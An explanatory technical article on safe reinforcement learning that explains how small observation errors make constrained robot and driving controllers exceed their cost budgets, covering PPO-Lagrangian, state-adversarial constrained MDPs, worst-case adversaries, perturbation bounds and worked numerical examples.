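# How observation errors make safe reinforcement learning policies violate their cost limits

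## Constrained policies, cost budgets and what the policy observes

Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to earn reward, while a second signal, the cost, counts how often the controller does something unsafe. A controller that stays safe on accurate sensor readings can fail badly when those readings are slightly wrong. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested a simulated car in 200-step episodes with a cost budget of 5. When each of the car's readings was shifted by at most 0.05, its cost per episode rose from 0.16 to 184. Its reward also rose, from 561 to 625, so the reward alone would not have revealed the failure.

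In reinforcement learning, a policy reads an observation at each step, picks an action, and receives a reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Safety can enter training either as a penalty in that reward or as a separate cost signal with its own budget. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI, argues against putting a penalty in the reward because a designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. Too small a penalty gives an unsafe policy, and too large a one may give a policy that never learns the task. With a separate cost budget, the designer states the tolerable amount of violation directly, and the training procedure sets the size of the penalty.

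### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $p(s'|s,a)$ giving the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward $r$, a cost $c$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Reward can be any number. Cost is never negative, and in most benchmarks it is simply 1 on a step with a violation and 0 on any other step. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and two numbers describe how well it does:

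$$V_r^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad V_c^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

$V_r^{\pi}$ and $V_c^{\pi}$ are the expected reward and expected cost of a policy $\pi$, with later steps counting for less. The problem is to find the policy with the largest $V_r^{\pi}$ among those with $V_c^{\pi} \le \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the cost budget. "Constrained policy" here means a policy trained this way.

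The constraint discounts future costs, whereas published results normally report undiscounted totals. With $\gamma = 0.995$, the value that Liu and colleagues use, a violation 200 steps ahead counts about 0.37 as much as an immediate one. The constraint also holds only on average over episodes, so a policy can stay within its budget and still have some episodes with very high costs.

Attacks and defences both rely heavily on two learned estimates. The reward critic $Q_r(s,a)$ estimates the discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The cost critic $Q_c(s,a)$ does the same for cost. Each is usually a neural network, and training moves its estimate for a step towards the reward (or cost) that the step produced plus $\gamma$ times the estimate for the next step. For a car driving just under its speed limit, a good cost critic gives full throttle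 a high value and braking a value near zero. The reward critic also gives full throttle its highest value, so the two objectives conflict.

### How PPO-Lagrangian trains a policy

Most of the policies in this literature come from PPO-Lagrangian. Its base is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps. The Lagrangian part turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by subtracting the excess cost from the reward, with a weight $\lambda$:

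$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ V_r^{\pi} - \lambda\,(V_c^{\pi} - \kappa).$$

If the policy is over budget, the inner minimisation pushes $\lambda$ up, and violations become more expensive. If it is under budget, $\lambda$ drifts down towards zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight as a learned price of violation, which is a good way to think of it. In practice training repeats four steps:

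1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate, for each action taken, how much more reward and how much more cost it brought than the policy's average behaviour in that state. These differences are the advantages $A_r$ and $A_c$.
3. Make actions with a high combined advantage $A_r - \lambda A_c$ more probable. PPO clips this update, so that one batch cannot change the policy too much.
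4. Adjust the weight by $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\hat{J}_c - \kappa)\big)$, where $\hat{J}_c$ is the average cost measured in the batch and $\alpha$ is a step size.

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this mixture and update, with one weight for each constraint. In step 4, for example, if the budget is 5, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the latest batch has an average cost of 25, the weight rises by 0.2. If a later batch has zero cost, the weight falls by 0.05.

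The simple rule tends to oscillate. The weight keeps growing while the cost is above budget, so by the time the cost has fallen, the weight is too high and the policy becomes overcautious. The weight then has to fall before the cycle starts again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, noticed that this rule is a form of integral control. They added a term that responds to the current excess and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing. Liu and colleagues trained their policies with this version. They also had to train the critics $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ separately, which their attacks need but PPO does not.

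PPO-Lagrangian is reasonably good at limiting cost. Across 18 navigation tasks, Ray and colleagues found that its budget overruns were less than 3% as large as those of unconstrained PPO. The figure was 59% for Constrained Policy Optimization, a rival method that recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update. However, PPO-Lagrangian's policies earned only about a quarter of unconstrained PPO's reward.

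The cost figure in step 4 comes from episodes that, in ordinary training, the policy collects with accurate observations, so $\lambda$ settles at a value that keeps the policy within budget under those conditions. The objective has no term for how the policy behaves when an observation is wrong.

### True state, observation and perturbation radius

So far the policy has acted directly on the state. A real robot has only sensor readings, so Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, write the observation as $o = h(s)$, a function of the physical state $s$. An observation perturbation adds an error $\delta$ to $o$. The policy then chooses its action from $o + \delta$, but the next state, reward and cost depend on the true $s$ and the action taken. Suppose a car is travelling at 1.52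 with a speed limit of 1.5, and its sensor shows 1.48. The car is speeding and incurs cost, but the policy acts as if it were slightly under the limit.

The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ caps the size of the error. Most studies apply the cap to each coordinate separately, so $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every $i$, or $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a true reading of 1.52 can become anything between 1.47 and 1.57. All the coordinates can shift at once, each in its own direction. The simulated car in the opening example has seven coordinates, so the error's Euclidean length can reach $0.05\sqrt{7}$, or about 0.13. For a drone with 17 coordinates and the same $\varepsilon$, it can reach about 0.21.

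An $\varepsilon$ means little without its units, because many training programs normalise observations before the policy's network receives them, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 and position one of 5, a radius of 0.05 in raw units is a tenth of a standard deviation for speed but only a hundredth for position. The same radius applied after normalisation allows errors of up to 0.025 in raw speed, half as large as before, and up to 0.25 in raw position, five times as large.

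Fan and colleagues apply their perturbation limits ($\varepsilon$) in raw units, before any normalisation, and choose them separately for each environment: 0.05 to 0.20 on most of their robot tasks, 0.01 to 0.05 on a drone task, and 0.003 to 0.007 in a driving simulator. The smaller limits in the driving simulator therefore don't prove that driving policies are the most fragile. Comparing attacks at equal $\varepsilon$ is risky unless they share the same task and units.

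### The test tasks

Three families of simulated tasks recur in this research. Attack papers most often use *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022), which has four robots: a ball, a four-wheeled car, a quadrotor drone and a four-legged "ant" with 33 observation coordinates. Two of its tasks are relevant here.

In **Run**, the robot earns reward for each bit of progress towards a distant target, and there are two ways to incur cost: crossing either side boundary of a corridor, or exceeding a speed limit. As a formula, with sideways position $y$ and speed $v$,

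$$c = \mathbf{1}\{|y| > y_{\text{lim}}\} + \mathbf{1}\{v > v_{\text{lim}}\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Fan and colleagues set the limits at 2 and 1.5 and cap the cost of a step at 1, whereas under the formula as Liu and colleagues give it, a step that breaks both rules costs 2.

In **Circle**, the robot earns reward for moving fast around a circle and staying near its circumference. The cost is $\mathbf{1}\{|x| > x_{\text{lim}}\}$, one unit for every step outside a safe strip. The strip is narrower than the circle, so a robot that follows the whole circle has to leave it.

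Both tasks deliberately put reward in conflict with safety, and the conflict is much stronger in Run. When Gronauer trained a car on Run with no constraint, it accumulated a cost of about 485 in a 500-step episode, 19.4 times the limit of 25. The best constrained policies earned 23% of its reward. On Circle, the unconstrained car's cost was 5.5 times the limit, and the best constrained policy earned 76% of its reward.

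*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym, an earlier OpenAI suite in which a robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box into place. The robot incurs a cost when it enters a marked hazard area, touches a pillar, knocks a fragile vase or bumps into a moving object. Observations typically combine motion sensors with a simulated lidar, which gives the distance and direction of nearby objects. Some versions replace these with camera images. In the original suite, the layout changes at random every episode so that a policy cannot rely on a memorised route. The newer suite also has tasks with a simple speed limit for walking robots.

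The third family is MetaDrive, a driving simulator in which a car must reach its destination through traffic. Papers that use it can define cost differently. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses nine versions, which combine three levels of road difficulty with three of traffic density, and counts collisions and leaving the road as costs. Fan and colleagues count only driving faster than 10 km/h. In their set-up, a crash or a road departure ends the episode without adding to the cost, so an episode cost of 12 means twelve steps of speeding, whether or not the car crashed.

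### Measuring reward and violations

**Episode cost** is the undiscounted sum of the costs in one episode, usually averaged over a few dozen episodes. It depends on episode length, which differs between papers even for the same task. The car's Run episode lasts 500 steps in Gronauer's original and 200 in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. Budgets also differ. The budget is 5 in those experiments and 10 in *Monotone Viability Learning*, while the benchmark *CRAX* (2026) counts a policy as safe if its episode cost is below 25. Some papers therefore report normalised cost, which *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) defines essentially as episode cost divided by the budget. A normalised cost above 1 means the policy exceeded its budget, and the car in the opening example would score about 37.

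The **violation rate per step** is the total cost over all test episodes divided by the total number of steps. It is needed because episode cost can make a policy look safer when it crashes early. For example, a drone that violates its limit on 10% of 300 steps has an episode cost of 30, while one that violates it on 40% of its steps but crashes after 50 has a cost of 20. Fan and colleagues observed this problem on the drone version of Circle. As they raised $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Total episode cost fell at the larger radii because the drone no longer flew long enough to accumulate it. Fan and colleagues therefore report the violation rate and the termination rate alongside the total when episode lengths change.

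The **share of episodes with a violation** is the fraction of test episodes whose cost is above zero. It distinguishes a policy that incurs a small cost in every episode from one that usually incurs none but occasionally incurs a very large one, a difference that averages hide. In a car navigation task, *Saute RL* (2022) reports an average episode cost of 13.7 for a policy trained with the method of Stooke and colleagues, but the cost was at least 48 in the worst tenth of episodes and at least 83 in the worst hundredth. The share does not show how large the violations were, so it needs to be reported with the episode cost.

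**Reward** is the undiscounted total per episode. It shows whether a defence has preserved the task, since a robot can usually stay within a speed limit by not moving. Reward also affects whether anyone would notice an attack. Liu and colleagues point out in their work on perturbations that an operator can usually track speed or distance to the goal from ordinary sensors, while a safety signal may stay at zero until a collision.

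## Why a policy close to its limit is fragile

When small observation errors pushed the simulated car over its speed limit, the car also earned more reward. Liu and colleagues explain this with two results about an optimal policy: it already uses its whole cost budget, and any policy that earns more reward than it does must exceed that budget. But most of the policies they attacked had used very little of their budgets. Those failures are easier to explain by looking at how close the robot comes to a violation on each step.

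### Feasible, optimal and tempting policies

The argument starts with three definitions, for a fixed cost budget $\kappa$:

- A policy $\pi$ is **feasible** if its expected cost is within budget, $V_c^{\pi} \le \kappa$.
- A feasible policy $\pi^*$ is **optimal** if no other feasible policy has a higher expected reward.
- A policy $\pi$ is **tempting** if it earns more than the optimal one, $V_r^{\pi} > V_r^{\pi^*}$.

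A tempting problem is one with at least one tempting policy.

Every tempting policy violates the cost limit, because it earns more reward than $\pi^*$, and $\pi^*$ has the highest reward of all feasible policies.

A policy that reads wrong observations still has some action probabilities in each true state, so the policy and the error together amount to a new policy. If the error raises the expected reward of $\pi^*$, this new policy is tempting and must exceed the cost limit. An unexpected rise in an optimal constrained policy's expected reward therefore means that it is violating its constraint, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a higher reward is desirable.

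The guarantee covers only an exactly optimal policy. A suboptimal policy can gain reward under attack and stay safe. For example, one of the cars that Liu and colleagues trained to resist attacks earned 9% more reward under attack, and its cost stayed at zero.

Whether a problem is tempting depends on the cost limit $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is larger than the total cost any policy could incur, every policy is feasible and the constraint has no effect. The limits in the benchmark tasks are much lower than that. In all 16 of Gronauer's environments, the unconstrained policy earned more reward than every constrained policy he trained, and its cost was 2.5 to 39 times the limit. Speed-limit tasks are tempting almost by design. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation, the designers set each robot's limit at half the top speed it reached after training.

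In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies on each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 25 fixed values of the penalty weight $\lambda$ and plotted reward against cost. Loosening the constraint raised reward nearly everywhere, but the size of the gain varied a great deal. In a task where a robot moves around a circle, reward climbed steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then almost levelled off. Where the curve is that flat, a policy's cost can grow a lot while its reward barely changes. A one-legged hopping robot trained with PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 1,683 at a cost of 25 under one cost limit and the same reward at a cost of 358 under a looser one, so reward alone could not distinguish the two policies. Part of this is due to imperfect training, since runs with a fixed weight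 averaged about 1,980 at a somewhat higher cost.

### Why the optimum spends its whole budget

Liu and colleagues also prove a lemma that the optimal policy in a tempting problem has an expected cost of exactly $\kappa$. Their proof shows that a policy whose expected cost is below $\kappa$ can always improve.

Suppose the budget is 5 and someone proposes an optimal policy with a cost of 2 and a reward of 500. Because the problem is tempting, some other policy earns more, say 800 at a cost of 32. Before each episode, toss a weighted coin and run the tempting policy for the whole episode with probability

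$$\alpha = \frac{\kappa - V_c^{\pi^*}}{V_c^{\pi'} - V_c^{\pi^*}} = \frac{5-2}{32-2} = 0.1,$$

where $\pi'$ is the tempting policy. Otherwise run the proposed optimum. The average cost is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 32 = 5$, which is within budget, and the average reward is $0.9 \times 500 + 0.1 \times 800 = 530$. The mixture beats the proposed optimum, so the proposed optimum was not optimal. The same construction works whenever the cost is below $\kappa$.

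The mixture's actions must depend on the result of the coin toss until the episode ends. An ordinary policy's actions depend only on the current state, so Liu and colleagues enlarge the policy class by adding a label that stays fixed through the episode. They also argue that most environments do not need the enlargement, because ordinary policies can usually reach every cost between a low one and a high one. This argument is not quite sufficient, because the policy whose cost equals the budget would also need a higher reward than the one below it.

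*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the result without the label, for the class of all stationary policies, meaning those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. The proof describes each policy by the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. A weighted average of two such descriptions describes another stationary policy, whose reward and cost are the same weighted averages as in the coin toss. The proof requires the full class, but a neural network of fixed size can represent only some stationary policies, so the lemma is an idealisation for trained controllers.

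The constraint also holds only in expectation. In the coin-toss example, nine episodes in ten have an average cost of 2 and the tenth has an average cost of 32. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that an optimal policy may have to randomise between a few deterministic ones to meet its constraint exactly. The survey also notes that if the best penalty weight $\lambda$ is above zero, the constraint is tight at the optimum, so the policy's expected cost equals the limit.

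A policy whose expected cost is already at its limit is fragile in the sense that any observation error that raises this cost, however slightly, takes it over the limit. The lemma does not determine how large the increase is, so it is equally consistent with a rise from 5 to 5.1 and a rise from 5 to 184.

### The speed-limit example

For example, a robot might have a speed limit of 1.5 m/s and earn reward in proportion to the distance it covers. Each step above the limit adds a cost of 1, and the budget is 5 per episode of 300 steps. Training has produced a policy that holds the measured speed at 1.48 m/s, so the robot never exceeds the limit if its sensor is accurate.

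If the sensor reads 0.05 too low throughout the episode, the measured speed is still 1.48, but the robot travels at 1.53. It exceeds the speed limit on all 300 steps, which is 60 times the budget, and the reward rises by about 3% because the robot travels farther. A policy that held the measured speed at 1.40 would travel at 1.45 under the same error and have no violations, but it would earn about 5% less reward when the sensor is accurate.

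Violations start abruptly as the error grows. A reading up to 0.02 too low causes none, but one slightly lower than that makes every step a violation. If the sensor instead reads 0.05 too high, the robot slows to 1.43 and loses a little reward but stays safe. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in four of their tasks, where errors chosen to lower the reward left their standard policies with an average cost of 1.2 or less.

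Training settles on 1.48 rather than 1.40 because the faster speed earns more reward and the cost is zero at any speed up to the limit. The policy keeps some distance from the limit only because the robot's speed varies randomly, so a policy that aims for 1.499 will sometimes cross the limit and incur a cost. The policy therefore learns a margin for the variation that occurs in training, which normally includes no sensor error.

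### Budget slack and distance from a violation

The 1.48 policy is fragile even though it has spent none of its budget. Two different kinds of closeness are involved. **Budget slack** is the cost a policy could still add before it exceeds its limit, $\kappa - V_c^{\pi}$. **State margin** is the distance between the robot's true state and the nearest state that incurs a cost, here 1.5 minus the speed. Four versions of the speed policy separate them:

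| Policy | Clean cost | Reward (sum of speeds) | Cost if the sensor reads 0.05 low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 1.40 | 0 | 420 | 0 |
| Holds 1.40, except five steps at 1.60 | 5 | 421 | 5 |
| Holds 1.48 | 0 | 444 | 300 |
| Holds 1.48, except five steps at 1.60 | 5 | 444.6 | 300 |

Whether the policy has spent its budget barely affects the size of the failure, because even an unspent budget can absorb only five bad steps out of 300, and a lasting sensor error produces far more. The state margin determines whether the error causes violations at all. Reducing that margin also earns much more reward than spending the budget. Moving from 1.40 to 1.48 earns 24 units, while spending the whole budget on five fast steps earns at most one.

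Liu and colleagues use the phrase "safety boundary" in two senses. After the lemma, they call the optimal policy vulnerable because it is on that boundary, meaning that its total cost is at the limit. Later they design an attack that acts only in risky states, because the robot may be far from the boundary, and so from danger, in other states. The lemma supports only the claim about total cost. A policy can reach its cost limit in a handful of steps and stay well away from danger for the rest of the episode.

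### What the attacked policies had spent

The settings listed in the paper's appendix make it possible to check which kind of closeness was at work. Liu and colleagues trained with a cost limit of 5 in all six tasks. Before any attack, the standard policies had these average episode costs:

| Task | Clean cost | Share of the budget of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, Run | 0.00 | 0% |
| Car, Run | 0.16 | 3% |
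| Ant, Run | 1.30 | 26% |
| Car, Circle | 1.32 | 26% |
| Ant, Circle | 4.47 | 89% |
| Drone, Circle | 4.55 | 91% |

Only the last two are near the position that the lemma describes. If an exhausted budget were the main cause of fragility, the drone and the car on Run should have been the hardest to push into large violations. Instead, their costs under the strongest attacks reached 0.79 and 0.92 per step, compared with 0.27 for the ant on Circle. The comparison is rough because a robot on Circle leaves its safe strip for only part of each lap, but it rules out budget exhaustion as the whole explanation. Discounting does not support that explanation either, since these are undiscounted totals and the discounted costs would be even lower.

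A small state margin fits the Run results much better. Training pushes the robots towards their speed threshold, as in the 1.48 example. This is an inference from the task and the costs, since the paper doesn't report the distribution of the robots' speeds relative to that threshold. A histogram of those speeds on clean episodes would show whether the inference is right.

Policies often finish training close to their cost limits, roughly as the lemma predicts. Spoor and colleagues found that, with a limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian finished training at average costs between 20 and 28 on all eight of their tasks. Many of Gronauer's constrained policies ended at 90% to 100% of their limits. The near-zero costs on Run therefore need a separate explanation.

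Part of the explanation may be that speeding for a few steps earns very little, as in the table of speed policies. Exploration noise, the random variation a policy adds to its actions during training, could also contribute, since it causes some of the violations. If testers switch the noise off, as Gronauer does, a policy that used up its cost budget in training can look almost perfectly safe. Spoor and colleagues measured costs during the last 5% of training, so this difference would not appear in their results.

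### How much one wrong observation can cost

Liu and colleagues also derive upper limits on the damage an observation error can do. Let $\nu(s)$ be the false observation that the policy receives in true state $s$. The one-step bound covers the case where only the current observation is wrong and all later ones are accurate:

$$\tilde V_c^{\pi,\nu}(s) - V_c^{\pi}(s) \;\le\; 2L\varepsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

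- $V_c^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected discounted cost from state $s$ with accurate observations, and $\tilde V_c^{\pi,\nu}(s)$ is the same cost with one wrong observation at the start.
- $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation radius.
- $L$ is the policy's smoothness constant. If two observations differ by a distance $d$, the policy's action probabilities differ by at most $Ld$ in total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of actions. A small $L$ means that the policy acts similarly on similar observations.
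- $C_m$ is the largest cost possible in one step.
- $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all available actions, that the next state is an unsafe one.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The formula multiplies a bound on how much the error can change the policy's actions by a bound on the cost of a changed action. The error can shift at most $L\varepsilon$ of the action probability. A changed action can incur a cost immediately, with probability up to $p_s$, and the proof assumes the maximum cost on every later step, which adds up to $\gamma C_m/(1-\gamma)$.

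With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $C_m = 1$, the factor in front of the bracket is 0.1 and the bracket is between 99 and 100, so one wrong reading can add at most about 10 to the expected cost. This is about a tenth of the largest possible discounted cost, $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, but twice a budget of 5.

If every observation in the episode can be wrong, the bound for a feasible policy becomes

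$$V_c^{\pi\circ\nu} \;\le\; \kappa + 2L\varepsilon C_m\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(\max_s p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $\pi\circ\nu$ is the policy acting on the false observations, $V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}$ is its expected discounted cost from the starting distribution, and $L$ now has to hold in every state. The term $1/(1-\gamma)$ adds up the one-step damage over the episode. The term with $(1-\gamma)^2$ allows for the fact that a misled policy drifts into states it would not normally visit.

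For the same numbers, the first bracket is $100 + 1{,}980 = 2{,}080$, and the bound is more than 20,000. The true discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound gives no information. Some of the excess comes from a slip in the last step of the proof, which doubles the drift term without a reason. Without that doubling, the bound would be about 10,800, which is still far too high to be useful. As printed, the formula drops below 100 only when $L\varepsilon$ is under about 0.0025, a twentieth of the value here. Liu and colleagues call their bounds tight because the added cost vanishes when $\varepsilon$ or $L$ goes to zero. That shows the bounds are right in the limit, but it doesn't show that they are close to the true cost at realistic error sizes.

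A cruder argument gives a tighter bound. With $L\varepsilon = 0.05$, the accurate and misled policies can be simulated side by side so that they choose the same action at least 95% of the time while they are in the same state. The chance that they have never differed falls to about half after 14 steps. If every step from the first difference onwards incurs the maximum cost, the discounted increase is at most 84. Unlike the earlier bound, this does not exceed the largest possible increase, but it is still too loose to be useful for a budget of 5.

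### Smoothness and distance from danger

The form of the bounds is more useful than their values. Both shrink as $L\varepsilon$ shrinks, so halving a policy's sensitivity to its observations lowers them as much as halving the sensor error. However, a policy with $L = 0$ ignores its observations, so it is immune to false ones but unable to do most tasks. In the speed example, the policy holds 1.48 by responding to the speed reading, so it also responds to any error in that reading.

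$L$ also depends on how random the policy is. For a single action drawn from a normal distribution, $L$ is roughly 0.4 times the slope of the average action divided by the standard deviation. With a slope of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, $L$ is about 4, and the one-step bound rises from 10 to 40. A deterministic policy that changes its action continuously with the observation has no finite $L$, even if the robot's behaviour looks perfectly smooth.

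Liu and colleagues take the term $p_s$ as a sign that a safe policy should keep away from unsafe states. The advice is sound, but $p_s$ hardly affects the result. With $\gamma = 0.99$, going from certain danger to no immediate danger lowers the bracket only from 100 to 99. The remaining 99 comes from assuming that one bad action leads to the maximum cost forever after.

An earlier line of the proof gives a more informative bound because it still contains the policy's actual future cost. Let $M$ be the highest expected cost of the policy, with accurate observations, from any state it could reach next. The one-step increase is then at most $2L\varepsilon(p_s C_m + \gamma M)$. If the policy recovers well enough that $M$ is 2, a single wrong reading adds at most 0.3 instead of 10, and at most 0.2 where no action leads straight to an unsafe state. This bound therefore reflects both the distance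 from danger and the policy's ability to recover. Recovery also explains why a lasting error is so much worse than a single one. The 1.48 policy would correct its speed as soon as it received an accurate reading, but with a constant bias it never receives one. Its only protection is the margin it already keeps, which is the idea behind [safety margins as a defence](#).

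## A formal model of constrained decisions under false observations

The speed-limit example used a single fixed error, a sensor that always read 0.05 too low. A policy is safe within a perturbation radius only if it is safe under every error within that radius, including errors that differ from one state to another. The formal model therefore includes an adversary that chooses the error in each state. This adversary can represent a real attacker or the worst pattern of sensor faults that the radius allows.

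Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, built the model for ordinary reinforcement learning, where there is a reward but no cost. They named it the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It extends the usual Markov decision process with a set $B(s)$ for each true state $s$, containing the states that an adversary may report in its place, normally those within $\varepsilon$ of $s$. At each step the adversary picks a report $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$, and the policy draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$. The reward and the next state still depend on the true $s$.

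Liu and colleagues add a cost, which also follows the true state, and a budget $\kappa$. The result is the state-adversarial constrained Markov decision process. Its aim is to find the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy

$$V_c^{\pi\circ\nu} \le \kappa \quad \text{for every adversary } \nu \text{ with } \nu(s)\in B(s).$$

A policy that meets this condition is robustly feasible. Liu and colleagues' formula does not specify which adversary to use when calculating the reward. The cautious choice is the adversary that lowers the reward most, which may not be the one that raises the cost most. The reward in the objective is then a guaranteed minimum, and the policy may receive more under other adversaries.

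The model differs from the older robust Markov decision process, in which the policy sees the true state but the transition probabilities are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues note that the older model suits changes in the robot itself, such as a different mass or limb length.

### A two-state example

Suppose a robot is in state A or state B, each with probability one half at every step, whatever it did before. It can go or stop. Going earns a reward of 1 in A at no cost, and a reward of 2 in B at a cost of 1. Stopping has no reward or cost. The average cost per step must be at most 0.1.

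With accurate observations, the robot should always go in A, where going is free. In B it can afford to go with probability 0.2, which gives a cost of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. The reward is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 2 = 0.7$. Now let the adversary report either state as the other:

| Report | Reward per step | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Always A | 1.5 | 0.5 |
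| A as B, and B as A | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Always reporting B lowers the reward the most, so it is the worst case in the unconstrained model, but it causes no extra violations. The reports that raise the cost to five times the budget also raise the reward.

To find the robust policy, let $x$ be the probability of going when the report is A, and $y$ the probability when it is B. In state B the adversary sends whichever report makes going more likely, so the worst cost is $0.5\max(x,y)$. Both probabilities must therefore be at most 0.2. The best robust policy goes with probability 0.2 whatever the report and earns 0.3. This is less than half of 0.7, and the robot earns no more even when every report is accurate. The loss is large because the adversary can make A and B indistinguishable. With a small radius it can confuse only neighbouring states, and the loss depends on how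 differently a good policy would act in them.

Sometimes no policy is robustly feasible. Suppose stopping in A also costs 1. With accurate observations nothing changes, because the robot never stops in A. But if the adversary always reports A, the robot goes with the same probability $x$ in both states, and the cost is $0.5(1-x) + 0.5x = 0.5$ for every $x$. A car has the same problem if it must brake for an obstacle ahead but must not brake with a lorry close behind, and its sensors can confuse the two situations. No training method can fix this, so the designer needs either a better sensor, which means a smaller $B(s)$, or a larger budget.

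### The cost under a known adversary

When both the policy and the adversary are fixed, they act together as one policy, $\pi(a|\nu(s))$. Its expected reward and cost satisfy a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V_f^{\pi\circ\nu}(s) = \sum_{a,\,s'}\pi(a|\nu(s))\,p(s'|s,a)\,\big(\gamma V_f^{\pi\circ\nu}(s') + f(s,a,s')\big),$$

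where $f$ is either the reward $r$ or the cost $c$. The false report appears only inside the policy, and everything else depends on the true state.

The equation can be solved by starting with any guess for the values, putting it into the right-hand side and repeating with the result. Liu and colleagues prove that this update is a contraction. Each round multiplies the largest error over all states by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge to a single solution.

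For the adversary that always reports A, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and initial estimates of zero, the estimated costs of A and B are 0 and 1 after one round, and 0.495 and 1.495 after two. They converge to 49.5 and 50.5. Their average is 50, which exceeds the discounted budget of $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. About 690 rounds reduce the error by a factor of a thousand. The proof applies to exact updates over all states, so it does not cover a neural network that learns from samples.

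### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

Finding the worst adversary for a given policy is an ordinary decision problem. The adversary's state is the true state $s$, and its action is the false report $\hat s$. The next state is $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a)$, and the adversary's reward is the quantity it tries to increase. Under standard conditions, such as finite sets of states and actions, this problem has a deterministic solution that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting state.

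Zhang and colleagues used this argument to show that a deterministic adversary can minimise the reward. Liu and colleagues adapted it to show that deterministic adversaries can also maximise the cost or the reward. Against a policy without memory, the adversary therefore gains nothing from randomness or its own memory. The 2021 paper *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* applies the same idea in practice by training the adversary with reinforcement learning.

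The highest cost that any allowed adversary can cause from state $s$, written $\bar V_c^{\pi}(s)$, satisfies

$$\bar V_c^{\pi}(s) = \max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\sum_{a}\pi(a|\tilde s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\left[c(s,a,s')+\gamma \bar V_c^{\pi}(s')\right].$$

This update is also a contraction. For deterministic policies, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, write it with a maximum over all actions the policy would choose under some allowed report, so the adversary no longer appears in the formula.

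The simple result would not hold under two changes to the adversary's task. If a sensor can only drift slowly, each error must be close to the previous one, so the adversary's state must include the previous error. If the adversary seeks a high cost while keeping the reward above some threshold, its problem is also constrained, and randomizing its choice of error can help.

### No policy is best from every starting state

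Choosing the policy is harder than choosing the adversary. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example of three states in a ring. The robot can stay or move to the next state. It earns a reward of 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. The adversary can report any state as any other, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The table gives the discounted reward from each starting state. All rows except the last come from their paper.

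| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum, accurate reports | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary optimum, worst reports | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The last four policies ignore the report, so the adversary cannot affect them. A deterministic policy that responds to the report gets no reward, because the adversary can always make it take the wrong action. Every deterministic policy therefore does worse than the coin toss from at least one of the three states. In an ordinary Markov decision process without constraints, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any randomized one.

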